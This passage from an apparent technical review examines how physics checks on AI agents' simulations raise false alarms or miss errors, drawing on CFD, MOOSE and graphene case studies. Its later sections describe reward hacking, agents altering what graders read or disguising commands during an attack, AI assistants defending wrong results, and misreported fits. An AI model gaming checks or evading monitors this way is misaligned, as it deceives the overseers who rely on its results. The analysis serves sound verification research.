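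The modellers set the limit to give the false-alarm rate they want. If they have too few trusted runs, they underestimate the spread of the minor patterns, so harmless changes fail too often. They also overestimate the spread of the largest patterns, which can hide real faults. A flag shows only that the two versions differ, and the new one may be closer to the true physics.

Reference runs should cover the range of methods an honest agent might use. Oza and colleagues ran the nozzle on four meshes before any agent attempted it. The finest mesh gave an exit pressure 3.16% below the theoretical value, so a 3% limit would have accepted the three coarser meshes and rejected the finest. Their 5% limit accepts all four.

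### Missing terms

A balance raises a false alarm if it omits something the simulation includes. Suppose a heater in a duct supplies 100 kW, but the air gains only 96 kW. The other 4 kW escapes through the walls, so a balance that ignores heat loss has a residual of 4%. If the walls have an area of 40 m², are 50°C warmer than the surroundings and lose 2 watts per square metre per degree, the expected loss is 2 × 40 × 50 = 4,000 watts, or 4 kW, and including it closes the balance.

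A mass balance without a storage term and the open-rotor limit applied to a ducted rotor both raise false alarms because they apply a correct law to a simpler system than the one the agent simulated.

### Random noise

Some simulations are random or chaotic, so their averages fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. As a rule of thumb, Merz and Shirts treat a deviation of more than about three standard deviations as a clear sign of a systematic error. Normally distributed noise exceeds this limit about 0.3% of the time, so a correct result that must pass 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. With a limit of two standard deviations, the chance is 61%.

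Collecting more data can make an honest run fail. Merz and Shirts compare the spread of the atoms' kinetic energy with the spread that theory predicts at the requested temperature. An error of 0.5 kelvin at 300 kelvin can pass as chance with 1,000 samples but fail decisively with 10,000, although it may matter less than other approximations in the simulation. They therefore recommend also looking at the size of the deviation. For example, one method of temperature control had a real fault, because it kept the average close to 300 kelvin but produced the spread expected at about 220 kelvin.

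### Runs that have not settled

A steadiness check correctly stops a nozzle run that needs more time, but some flows never become steady during the simulated period. In CFD Forge's Mach 2 step, a shock wave forms in front of the step. By a simple estimate, the slowed air behind the shock needs an opening of at least 82% of the channel's height, but the step leaves only 80%. Air builds up and pushes the shock upstream, and the shock was still moving when the run ended.

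A steadiness check would reject this correct result, so Oza and colleagues do not apply one to flows over the step. At Mach 3, the air needs only 72% of the height, so the shock can stand still. The same shape may therefore need a steadiness check at one speed but not at another.

### Errors in the check itself

Two defects in CFD Forge's checks stopped healthy runs. One was in the code that searched the solver's log for signs of a crash. When OpenFOAM starts, it prints a line about how it will handle invalid arithmetic, and the check classified this line as a fatal error. The language model had instructions to trust the checks, so it proposed stopping the run, and the code accepted the proposal. After Oza and colleagues corrected the search, the original simulation output passed.

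The other defect was in the mass-balance check, which compared values across a restart. It affected a Mach 3 run that passed only after the researchers fixed the check and resumed the work under supervision. They do not count that pass as an unattended result.

Oza and colleagues replayed both defects and confirmed that the gate could not correct itself. With the false crash report, all four controllers rejected the healthy run. With the faulty mass balance, the three controllers that relied on the check results stopped a run that only needed more time. The model that judged the evidence without those results requested more time in all five repeats. Neither defect let a wrong result pass.

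A larger audit found similar errors in robotics, where programs decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for differences between the instructions and the checking code in 142 tasks from three benchmarks. They recreated the suspicious cases in simulation and confirmed 61 defects. In 40 of these, the code accepted incomplete work, and in the other 21 it rejected valid work.

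In one task, the robot had to pick up two bottles, one with each arm. The checker also required both bottles to be at the centre of the table, which the instruction did not mention. A scripted demonstration had passed this checker, but it tested only one way of doing the task. Although these checkers test tasks rather than conservation laws, a physics check tried on only one correct design can have the same flaw.

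### How many flags are right

When few agents cheat, most of the submissions a check flags can be honest, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 submissions are gamed and the other 980 are correct. A check that catches 90% of the gamed submissions and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones would flag 18 gamed submissions and 49 correct ones.

| | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.5% false-alarm rate |
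|---|---|---|
| Gamed submissions flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Correct submissions flagged | 49 | 4.9 |
| All flags | 67 | 22.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 79% |

If p is the share of submissions that are gamed, d the share of those that the check catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching more of the gamed submissions would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. At a 5% false-alarm rate, only 29% of flags would be correct even if the check caught all 20 gamed submissions. Reducing false alarms would help far more because honest submissions outnumber gamed ones 49 to 1.

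Running a second check on the 67 flagged submissions can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it flags about 16 of the gamed submissions and 2 or 3 of the correct ones, so 87% of the submissions flagged by both checks are gamed. Errors are often correlated, though. For example, two energy balances that both ignore heat loss will flag the same honest result.

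The calculation also changes if some honest submissions are wrong. Suppose that 20 submissions are gamed, 280 contain honest mistakes and 700 are correct, and that the check catches 90% of all wrong results. It now flags 305 submissions, of which 270 (89%) are wrong but only 18 (6%) are gamed. The check would help engineers decide which designs to build, but it would be nearly useless as evidence of cheating.

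Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, reports false alarms on real research problems. Twelve outside scientists submitted 72 tasks, and the system solved 64 correctly. Its final audit, which includes checks of conservation, symmetry and physical bounds, flagged six of those 64 correct solutions, or 9%. Consultation resolved five of the six. Yang gives a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, counting only the unresolved flag and dividing by all 72 tasks. The 9% better reflects the burden on reviewers, since someone had to deal with all six flags. Yang works for the company developing the system, but an independent coordinator managed the test.

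Yang estimates that a person would need two to four hours to carry out the system's mathematical checks on one problem. If each flag took as long to review, reviewing all 67 flags would take 134 to 268 hours. At the lower false-alarm rate, reviewing the 23 flags would take 46 to 92 hours and uncover the same 18 gamed submissions.

### When the violation is a discovery

Physicists have sometimes found something new because a result seemed to break an accepted law. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. If the electron and the remaining nucleus were the only products, every electron from a given kind of decay would carry almost the same energy. Experiments in the early twentieth century instead found a wide range of energies, most of them well below the expected value. Niels Bohr considered that energy might not be conserved in these decays. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed that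 an unseen particle carried away the missing energy. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

An energy check would have flagged the measurements even though they were correct. Energy was conserved, but the balance left out a particle, just as the duct balance left out heat loss.

The law that a check assumes can itself be wrong, as parity symmetry was. Under parity symmetry, the mirror image of any physical process can also occur, at the same rate. Physicists assumed that this held for all forces, but in 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes beta decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues then lined up the spins of cobalt nuclei and found that more electrons came out against the direction of the spin than along it. A mirror reverses the spin relative to the electrons' direction, so in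 the mirror image more electrons would come out along the spin. Because the two processes don't occur at the same rate, a check for parity symmetry would have rejected the correct result.

These cases matter most for agents that analyse real measurements. An agent designing a duct with OpenFOAM cannot discover a real violation of mass conservation, because the solver's equations assume it. If 3% of the air goes missing in such a simulation, either the result or the check is wrong.

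Some test environments deliberately use laws that differ from real ones. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 real laws to create 108 new ones, so that an AI model cannot succeed by remembering the textbook. The model chooses the conditions of simulated experiments, such as masses and distances, and must work out the law from the results. Each law appears in three experimental settings, which gives 324 tasks.

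Suppose gravity in one of these worlds weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Doubling the distance then divides the force by eight, while the textbook law divides it by four. A check built on the textbook law would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

Other checks could still work if they rely on fewer assumptions. Zheng and colleagues adjust the units of the physical constants so that the altered laws remain dimensionally consistent. For the inverse-cube law, the gravitational constant needs an extra factor of length. A dimensional check passes only if it uses the new units. Two bodies that attract each other this way still conserve energy, but the formula for it changes. A check with the textbook formula would report a drift in energy, while a method that recovers the conserved quantity from the motion could find the new formula.

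### What to do with a flagged result

With an "inconclusive" verdict like CFD Forge's, a checker doesn't have to treat a doubtful result as either right or wrong. In the system by Taverniers and colleagues, a warning also blocks acceptance, but only a clear failure can trigger an automatic repair. This prevents the system from altering a sound simulation just to remove a warning. The drawback is delay, because the result can't be used until someone investigates. Benchmark designers must also decide how to score these results. Scoring them as zero penalises honest work, but leaving them out of the average rewards agents for submitting work that nobody can check.

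Human review can resolve these cases, but at these base rates it quickly becomes expensive, so cheaper tests should come first, such as repeating the run with a smaller time step or recalculating the residual with separate code. The likely causes that *AutoMOOSE* uses to choose repairs could also give a reviewer a starting point. A system can refer some problems to a person before any simulation runs. For example, the version of GEOS that Taverniers and colleagues tested cannot combine one way of creating a fault in the rock with one type of well. When a request needs both, their system asks for human review instead of letting the simulation crash.

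Reviewers also need to know the assumptions behind the simulation. CFD Forge records where each setting came from. For the Mach 2 step, the user specified three values and the system filled in nine defaults, such as the inlet pressure and the end time. Taverniers and colleagues log each default their code supplies and the reason for it. Their log does not cover values the language model set, so the assumption that caused the alarm may be missing from it.

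Keeping the raw output is also useful because it let Oza and colleagues clear the run with the false crash report without rerunning the simulation. But changing a check after it rejects a result can also let a bad result pass. Song, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by testing each repaired checker on the cases that exposed the defects. They also confirmed that the repaired checkers accept 1,233 expert demonstrations. A physics check needs the same two tests, one on known faults and one on varied correct results, and both take time to build.

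If an agent can switch off a check by recording an assumption, it can game the check. It could explain missing energy as heat loss, or describe an unfinished run as a flow that never settles. The task's owner can reduce this risk by fixing the main assumptions before the run and requiring approval for later changes, but honest agents then have to wait whenever a design needs an assumption the owner did not foresee.

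## Wrong results that pass every check

A wrong result can satisfy a physical law exactly, because a single law usually leaves much of the result undetermined.

### More velocities than equations

A mass conservation check leaves many of a simulation's velocity values undetermined. Suppose a two-dimensional simulation of the duct has 10,000 cells, 100 in each direction, on a staggered grid, a common layout that stores velocities on the faces between cells. *Discretize first, filter next* (2024) explains that a two-dimensional grid of this kind with N cells has 2N velocity values and one mass-balance equation per cell, so this simulation has 20,000 values and 10,000 equations. Even if mass balances perfectly in every cell, those equations fix at most 10,000 of the values, and the conditions at the walls and openings fix only a few hundred more. A global check that inflow equals outflow supplies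 only one equation.

A stream function is an easy way to construct flows that balance in every cell. It assigns a number to every corner of the mesh, and the flow through each face is the difference between the numbers at its two ends. If the corners going round a cell have the values 2, 7, 4 and 1, the differences are +5, −3, −3 and +1, so six units leave the cell and six enter. The total is zero whatever the numbers are, because each corner's value is added once and subtracted once. *A fast lattice Green's function method for solving viscous incompressible flows* (2016) states the converse for an unbounded three-dimensional grid, where every flow that balances in every cell comes from a three-dimensional version of such a function.

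Flows that balance equally well can produce very different drag. Take slow, smooth flow between two flat walls, with average speed U, and let y be the height above the lower wall as a fraction of the gap. The correct speed is 6Uy(1 − y). The wrong profile 30Uy²(1 − y)² carries the same amount of air and is also zero at both walls. Friction depends on how steeply the speed rises from the wall, and the wrong profile starts out flat, so its friction is zero. An agent could also mix the two profiles:

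| Share of the wrong profile | Speed in the middle | Wall friction | Mass residual in every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50U | Correct | 0 |
| 50% | 1.69U | Half the correct value | 0 |
| 90% | 1.84U | A tenth of the correct value | 0 |

The profile is the same all along the duct, so the flow into every cell equals the flow out. There are infinitely many mixtures, and an agent could choose one with a believable drag.

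A momentum balance in every cell would expose these mixtures. It adds 20,000 equations and 10,000 unknown pressures, bringing both totals to 30,000, which is usually enough to leave one answer. But the checker then needs every equation that a solver uses, and those equations have to be correct. If an agent could set the viscosity in each cell, it could make the 50% mixture satisfy the momentum balance too, by halving the pressure drop and making the air in the middle 3.5 times less viscous than the air at the walls.

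A simulation can also obey physical laws but leave out what the task requires. *WorldSolver* averages one score for obeying physical laws with another for showing the requested events on video. A simulation that satisfied every tested law but showed none of the events would score 50 out of 100. The best of the seven agents averaged 48.7, partly because programs that failed to run scored zero.

### A graphene simulation in six stages

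Errors can also pass the checks when nobody is trying to game them. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no training in heat or fluid flow used AI assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the simulated process, argon, hydrogen and methane flow through a hot tube at low pressure. The methane leaves carbon on a copper foil, and the hydrogen removes some of it.

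The researcher used two assistants to write input files for MOOSE: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with a switch to GPT-5.5 partway through. Asking for the whole simulation in one prompt never produced a file for which the solver reached a solution. The researcher then built the simulation in six stages and set a test for each one in advance:

| Stage | What it adds | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 kelvin at both ends, 1,273 kelvin in the heated zone |
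| 2 | Methane | No methane disappears without a reaction |
| 3 | Gas flow | The gas in the middle moves at twice the inlet speed |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | The gas speeds up as its density falls |
| 5 | Methane in gas of varying density | Mass error below 1%, and no methane disappears without a reaction |
| 6 | Graphene growth | Coverage between 0 and 1, methane balance within 0.3%, and the stage 5 result returns when the reaction is off |

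Each assistant went through the stages twice, first with only the geometry and operating conditions, then with four additional instructions based on published research, such as which form of the methane equation to use. The instructions reduced the number of prompts from 36 to 9 for GPT and from 16 to 10 for Claude, but they did not prevent every error.

Chiang and He use the term "false summit" for a simulation that reaches a solution and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics, and "silent drift" for an unchecked number that carries over from stage to stage.

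### Methane that disappeared without a reaction

As the gas heats in the tube, its density falls about fourfold and its speed rises to match. The amount of methane it carries is its density times its speed times methane's share of the mass. Without the published instructions, both assistants chose a MOOSE component that leaves out the density.

If methane moved only with the gas, the correct equation would keep its share constant. The wrong equation keeps speed times share constant, so a fourfold rise in speed would cut the share to a quarter. Methane also spreads quickly by diffusion, and the size of the error varied between versions. In one version, the share dipped by about 0.7%, centred on the copper. In another, which had effectively removed transport by the moving gas, it fell to about 27% of its inlet value. Both results looked plausible because a real reaction at the copper would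 also use up methane.

Turning off the reactions exposes the error, because methane should then have the same share everywhere. Chiang and He recommend rejecting the model if that share differs by more than 0.01% between the inlet and outlet, and their corrected model passes. Comparing every cell, as in stage 2, is safer because the share could dip over the copper and recover before the outlet.

A methane balance could also reveal the error, provided the checker included the density. If the checker used the assistant's formula to calculate the flow, the balance could close despite the error. An ordinary mass balance did expose one attempted repair, which combined values from cell centres and cell faces and had a mass error of 4.4%.

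### An inlet speed four times too high

The request specified a total gas flow of 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute, measured at standard temperature and pressure. The pressure in the tube is about 950 times lower, so the gas expands. At 300 kelvin, in a tube 2.54 cm wide, it should enter at 3.45 m/s. GPT's file used 14.6 m/s, which is the result of the same calculation at the furnace temperature of 1,273 kelvin, so GPT may have used the wrong temperature.

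The stage 3 test compared the speed in the middle with the speed at the inlet. That ratio is the same for any inlet speed, so the file passed. Mass is also conserved at any inlet speed. The error went undetected for 13 prompts, through stages 4 and 5, until stage 6.

In the work of Taverniers and colleagues, the mass balance closed even when the model injected carbon dioxide at the wrong rate. They list undetected setup errors as one of four recurring failures when language models write simulation inputs. The remedy for the inlet speed is to calculate it by hand from the request and compare the result with the value in the file.

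### Copper that filled 200 times too fast

The largest error came from Claude while it was following the published instructions. In stage 6 the simulation tracks θ, the share of the copper that graphene covers:

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch) / Γ

J_dep is the rate at which carbon settles, J_etch is the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ is the amount of carbon in a full layer. J_dep should include the factor (1 − θ), because carbon settles only on bare copper. Claude's first three revisions all contained faults:

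| Revision | Faults found later |
|---|---|
| First | No (1 − θ) factor and no removal by hydrogen |
| Second | A reaction with no effect on the gas, a fixed methane value and inconsistent units |
| Third | An inverted formula for gas density |

In the third revision, graphene covered 98.5% of the copper after half a second, which Chiang and He estimate was about 200 times too fast. The solver reached a solution, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance closed almost to rounding error. A mass balance accounts for the methane the reaction uses but does not test whether the reaction runs at the right speed.

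The researcher questioned this result repeatedly, and Claude kept defending it. It cited a low Damköhler number, meaning the reaction is slow compared with the movement of the gas. That could explain why the methane share hardly changed, but not why the copper filled so fast. Claude's arguments became more detailed, but the faults remained until someone compared the equations and code with published sources, term by term.

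A rough estimate of the filling time would have exposed the problem. Chiang and He recommend calculating Γ/J_dep independently and auditing any model that fills the copper more than ten times faster than that. They expect filling to take roughly 100 seconds. Their estimate may be too low, because the values in GPT's final models (Γ = 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol/m² and J_dep = 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ mol/m²/s) give nearly 900 seconds, but a filling time of half a second fails the test with either figure. A tighter limit check would also have caught the problem, because the correct coverage levels off at 95%. A dimensional check could have caught the inverted density formula, which gives the wrong units.

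GPT made almost the opposite mistake. A faulty density formula reduced its reaction nearly to zero, so nearly the same amount of methane left the tube as entered it, and the balance was nearly perfect. GPT also attributed the lack of reaction to a low Damköhler number.

The study covers one person and one reactor, so it can show how such errors survive checks but not how common they are. The assistants had no score to improve, so these errors are best treated as mistakes rather than reward hacking. They still weaken the case for asking an agent to confirm its own result, because an agent can defend a mistake as persistently as it would a hack.

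### Reading the equations from the input file

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) divides agents' mistakes into three kinds by how visible they are. Suppose a user asks for a molecular simulation at 300 kelvin with a time step of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond is a benign error, because the result is still valid. A temperature of 3,000 kelvin is a loud error, because the result is obviously wrong. A step of 3 femtoseconds is a silent error, because the run finishes but its thermodynamics are wrong. A repeat run with a shorter step could expose that error, so the paper's claim that only inspecting the simulation script can catch silent errors is too strong for the time step, but it fits a case like the inlet speed.

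Song and colleagues automated this inspection for MOOSE. Their benchmark, MooseBench, consists of 220 written requests, each with an expert's input file. For the files that ran, these are the results behind the error rate of 41–60% given earlier:

| Model | Files that ran | Wrong problem | Every check satisfied | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 | 13 |
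| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 | 6 |

In a separate test, GPT-6.1 Terra did better, but 30% of its files that ran set up the wrong problem. The OpenAI models had reasoning turned off, and all the models wrote these files without running them. A current agent that can reason and test its work would probably make fewer mistakes.

Of the 180 wrong files from the three models, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition. Conservation checks would miss many of these errors. For instance, a simulation with the wrong thermal conductivity for a metal can still conserve heat.

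The checker can work without running the solver because a MOOSE file is a list of named objects, and each object adds a known term to an equation. For a heated plate, the equation might be

ρc ∂T/∂t = ∇·(k∇T) + q

where T is temperature, ρc is the heat needed to warm a unit volume by one degree, k is the conductivity and q is the heat supplied. Three objects supply the three terms. If the file has no heat source object, the simulation has no q.

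The checker reads a file in five steps:

1. Look up each object in a table that gives its mathematical term.
2. Find the coefficients, including any that the file defines elsewhere.
3. Simplify the equations, so that two conduction terms with k = 10 and k = 20 count as one term with k = 30.
4. Pair each term, boundary condition and starting condition with its counterpart in the specification. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million.
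5. Mark each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved.

If a file contains an object that is not in the table, the file remains unresolved, so an agent cannot pass by using unfamiliar components. The comparison does not use a language model.

The simplification in step 3 is a major reason the checker accepted all 962 harmless rewrites. A simpler comparison of objects and numbers flagged 742 of them, for changes such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two. The 1,313 changes to the physics included deleted terms, doubled coefficients and reversed signs. The checker did not flag 27 of these. It marked 9 as unresolved, and in the other 18 a deleted term left no equation for it to reconstruct.

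Song and colleagues also ran some of these altered files. All 77 harmless rewrites left the solution unchanged, while 75 of the 80 comparable changes to the physics altered it.

They then solved some of the models' files to see whether the errors affected the results. Of 63 files with a confirmed error, 56 gave a result more than 1% away from the expert's. The median difference was almost twice the size of the correct solution. Of 48 files that satisfied every check, only 6 were off by more than 1%.

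Two of those six were off by about 100% even though they had the right equations. The chemical changes took place in a layer about 0.3 mm thick, which neither the model's mesh nor the expert's could resolve because their cells were at least 1 mm wide. Reading the equations does not check the mesh. It can also raise a false alarm when a file contains the right problem in an unfamiliar form, as in one case where the model had turned the stretching of an elastic bar into an equivalent diffusion problem.

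### A correct file and a wrong specification

A checker that relies on a specification written by the model can carry the model's misreading of the request into the file. To measure this, Song and colleagues had each model write a specification and an input file, then repair the file once after either its own review or the checker's report.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers gradually corrected the errors in its specifications. The scores show how closely the repaired files matched the experts' versions, where 1 is a perfect match:

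| Specification errors corrected | After self-review | After the checker's report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| One third | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| All that could be corrected | 0.826 | 0.864 |

The files scored 0.811 before repair, so the checker made them worse when it used GPT-5.4's uncorrected specifications. In 54 cases, a file got worse after the checker's report. In 30 of these, the checker had reported a mismatch with a faulty specification, and GPT-5.4 had changed the file to match that specification. More files ran after the checker's report than after self-review (143 against 138), so the worse repairs would have scored higher on a test that only checked whether the files ran.

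The wrong inlet speed in the graphene study could have passed in the same way. The request gave a flow in cubic centimetres per minute, which someone had to convert into a speed. If GPT had written 14.6 m/s into both the specification and the input file, the two would have agreed. The person who owns the task should therefore write the specification, or at least check its numbers.

Some code also has no fixed list of objects to look up. During one of the graphene runs, Claude wrote a new C++ component, which the table of known MOOSE objects could not have contained. Ordinary Python simulations are harder still, because a programmer can write the same equation in many ways.

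A language model can try to read such code instead. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) collected 32 Python simulations and planted defects, such as a reversed sign, in a copy of each. With its higher reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93% of the programs correctly from the code alone, and running them added 1.9 percentage points. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash often rejected faulty programs for the wrong reason. Even with more reasoning, it missed every planted defect in 31% of the faulty programs it rejected.

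In another test, eight open-weight models were given a program, its equations, a description and sample output. They reported a conflict in 63% of the cases where the program was faulty, but also in 47% of the cases where all four agreed. The planted defects often made the output grow without limit or become NaN (not a number), so errors that still produce a plausible flow are probably harder to find.

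### Models that miss their own data

Comparing a simulation with measurements can catch errors that conservation checks miss, but someone has to act on the comparison. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt gave agents written descriptions and measurements of devices. The agents had to model each device using standard components and adjust the components' properties until the model matched the data. For the four simulated devices, the agents also received the noise level of the measurements.

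An agent could judge its fit by dividing the model's typical error by the noise. A good model scores close to 1, because it cannot predict the noise. Frochte and Schmidt set the limit at √2, or about 1.41, which is the score when the model's own error is as large as the noise.

Nine of the 16 language models met this limit at least once. Of their 138 runs on the simulated devices, 58 failed. In 39 of the failures, the agent delivered a model whose error on its own fitting data exceeded the limit, at a median of 3.6 times the noise. In 37 of those 39, the agent's own reported errors were already above the limit.

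Twenty-three reports mentioned the excess error or a limitation of the model. Ten described the fit as close to the noise, although their own numbers put it above the limit. Four gave the numbers without an assessment. The original task did not state the limit, and many of the agents disclosed the problem, so these cases look more like poor decisions to accept a fit than gaming.

Agents did better when the task gave them a clear criterion. Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations of model and task that had often failed. None of the nine runs with the original instructions succeeded, but 13 of the 24 runs in which the task stated the limit did. No agent that knew the limit described a fit above it as close to the noise. The successful runs also avoided the common mistake of reconstructing sudden steps in the device's input as gradual ramps.

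### A perfect fit that creates energy

One model of a battery-powered motor matched all of its data but violated conservation of energy. Its error was at most 1.03 times the noise, and it also passed five experiments that the agent never saw. In one 20-second experiment, the modeled motor drew 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

In a motor of this kind, the same constant links speed to voltage and current to torque. The agent had used two separate constants, 0.614 for voltage and 1.158 for torque. The current i follows

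L di/dt = U − Ri − k_e ω

where L is the inductance, U the battery voltage, R the resistance, k_e the voltage constant and ω the speed. Dividing L, U, R and k_e by the same number leaves the current unchanged. The torque constant is not in this equation, so the torque and the speed stay the same too. The experiments measured only current and speed, so no amount of further data of that kind could have revealed the error. A power balance exposed it at once.

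Other errors can pass both the data and the energy check. In the same task, the simulated device's friction grew with speed, but three successful runs modelled it as a constant torque. The output speed stayed within 15% of its average after start-up, so the real friction varied by less than 3 newton-metres, while the brake applied 50 to 600. Both kinds of friction turn motion into heat and have the right units, so both pass the energy and unit checks. Frochte and Schmidt found that only a load heavy enough to nearly stop the device would distinguish them at the accuracy they required.

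Changing the device can expose errors that don't show up in the original data. On another task, a sled on a spring, 19 models matched the data. When the researchers raised the mass or the spring's stiffness by 50%, both in the device and in the models, only 6 of the 19 stayed within the limit in every experiment. Most of the others slightly exceeded it in one experiment.

### What each kind of check can detect

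The table below combines these cases with the errors described earlier. "Yes" means a suitable check of that kind can detect the error, although a particular set of tests may not include that check, as the results with planted faults showed. "Sometimes" means detection depends on the case. The table assumes that the checker does its own calculations, and that equation reading has a correct specification and covers the code. It omits edited score files, which involve no physics.

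| Error | Conservation | Dimensions | Limits | Symmetry and repeated runs | Equation reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps that add energy | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Two constants where a motor has one | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Density missing from the methane equation | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong inlet speed | No | No | No | No | Yes |
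| Reaction 200 times too fast | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Mesh too coarse | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Invented velocities that conserve mass | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Program that always returns one answer | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Wrong kind of friction that fits the data | No | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

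## What happens when agents are optimised against the checks

Testing a check on planted faults and unintentional mistakes measures how often it misses errors that weren't selected to pass it. The mix of errors changes when an agent makes many attempts or trains on the check's results, because optimisation keeps whatever the check accepts. The wrong results that survive are therefore the ones the check is worst at catching.

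### An impossible task and 200 attempts

Suppose a brief requires a duct that loses at most 1% of the air's pressure, but every duct that fits the available space loses at least 2%. Every correct result then fails. If each independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of giving a wrong result that passes every check, the chance of getting at least one such result in n attempts is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one wrong result passes |
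|---|---|
| 8 | 4% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

After 200 attempts at an infeasible task, the agent probably has a design that passes, and that design is certainly wrong, even though the check catches 99.5% of wrong results. On a feasible task where 30% of attempts were correct and another 0.5% were wrong but passed, 98% of the accepted results would be correct.

An engineer who sees only the accepted design can't tell these two situations apart, so the verifier should record how many attempts the agent made before that design was accepted. The calculation also assumes that the agent learns nothing between attempts. An agent that learns from its rejections will probably need fewer attempts.

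Real benchmarks contain tasks that may be impossible. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes the cybersecurity benchmark behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The owner of a design task can sometimes avoid setting an impossible target by comparing it with a physical limit before any agent starts work.

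### Four routes past a physics check

An agent could pass a balance check by changing a reported value until the residual falls below the tolerance. This is an inference for physics, but agents on programming tasks have written code to satisfy a particular test instead of solving the problem.

An agent may move its error into quantities that nobody measures. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model with a verifier that checked only part of each answer, and the errors became concentrated in the unchecked part. The claim that this could happen in flow simulations is also an inference.

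An agent could choose the assumptions that a check relies on, for example by claiming a heat loss or a source that explains a missing quantity. The nearest documented behaviour is in Huang and colleagues' open-ended research tasks, where models built their own evaluations and graded themselves.

**Altering what the check reads** is the best-documented route. Agents writing GPU code replaced the timing functions. Hochberg reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. The changes did not reach the logs that OpenAI's graders read.

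None of these documented cases involved a simulation of a flow or a structure.

### How training on an imperfect verifier can reduce correctness

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Moya and colleagues analyse a simple version of this process. A fixed verifier gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. Accepted answers can be correct or wrong, but all get the same reward, so the reward does not favour the correct ones.

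Reward can therefore rise while correctness falls. Suppose the verifier rejects only wrong answers and accepts 80% of all answers, but a quarter of those it accepts are wrong. Then 60% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 85% but 35% of accepted answers are now wrong, only about 55% of all answers are correct.

The main result gives the exact condition under which the wrong share grows. Two terms must add up to more than zero:

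- The first, called hack bias, is never negative. For given effects of training on each kind of answer, it grows with the share of accepted answers that are already wrong, because common answers contribute more to each training update.
- The second, called leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted answers over correct ones. For a duct agent, learning to produce small residuals might have this effect, since it could favour adjusted results even more than honest ones. Leakage can also be negative and outweigh the bias.

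In the simplest example, with one correct and one wrong answer that are both accepted, whichever is more common at the start becomes more common relative to the other. Moya and colleagues also simulated a more complex case. Correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

A second result is that no program can tell from the training records alone whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. Two worlds could have the same verifier and the same training run, with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. Both would produce identical records, because training uses only the verifier's verdicts and never the true correctness.

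A developer who trains an agent on a mass balance can't find the errors that check misses by running more mass balances. Information from outside the reward, such as a separate momentum balance or a comparison with a known solution, can reveal them.

The analysis assumes that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the average reward without sampling noise. Physics checks sometimes reject honest work. Moya and colleagues note that the limit on detection still holds in that case, but their guarantees about restoring correctness do not directly apply.

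They also tested the idea on a real but very small model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

Audits reversed this. An audit checks whether an accepted answer is correct, and the method uses the wrong answers it finds to steer training away from similar ones. Auditing every accepted answer led to 97.2% of test answers being correct, and auditing about one in four led to 95.2%. This is encouraging, but the hint made the cheat easy to find and gave every wrong answer a similar form, so a quarter of them represented the rest well. Wrong simulations vary much more, and auditing one could mean running another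 solver for hours.

### When penalties favour better-hidden cheating

A developer can also punish cheating when a monitor detects it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that gain reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If breaking a rule still yields more reward on average, training can teach the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle. More training can then reduce safety by making the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove this incentive.

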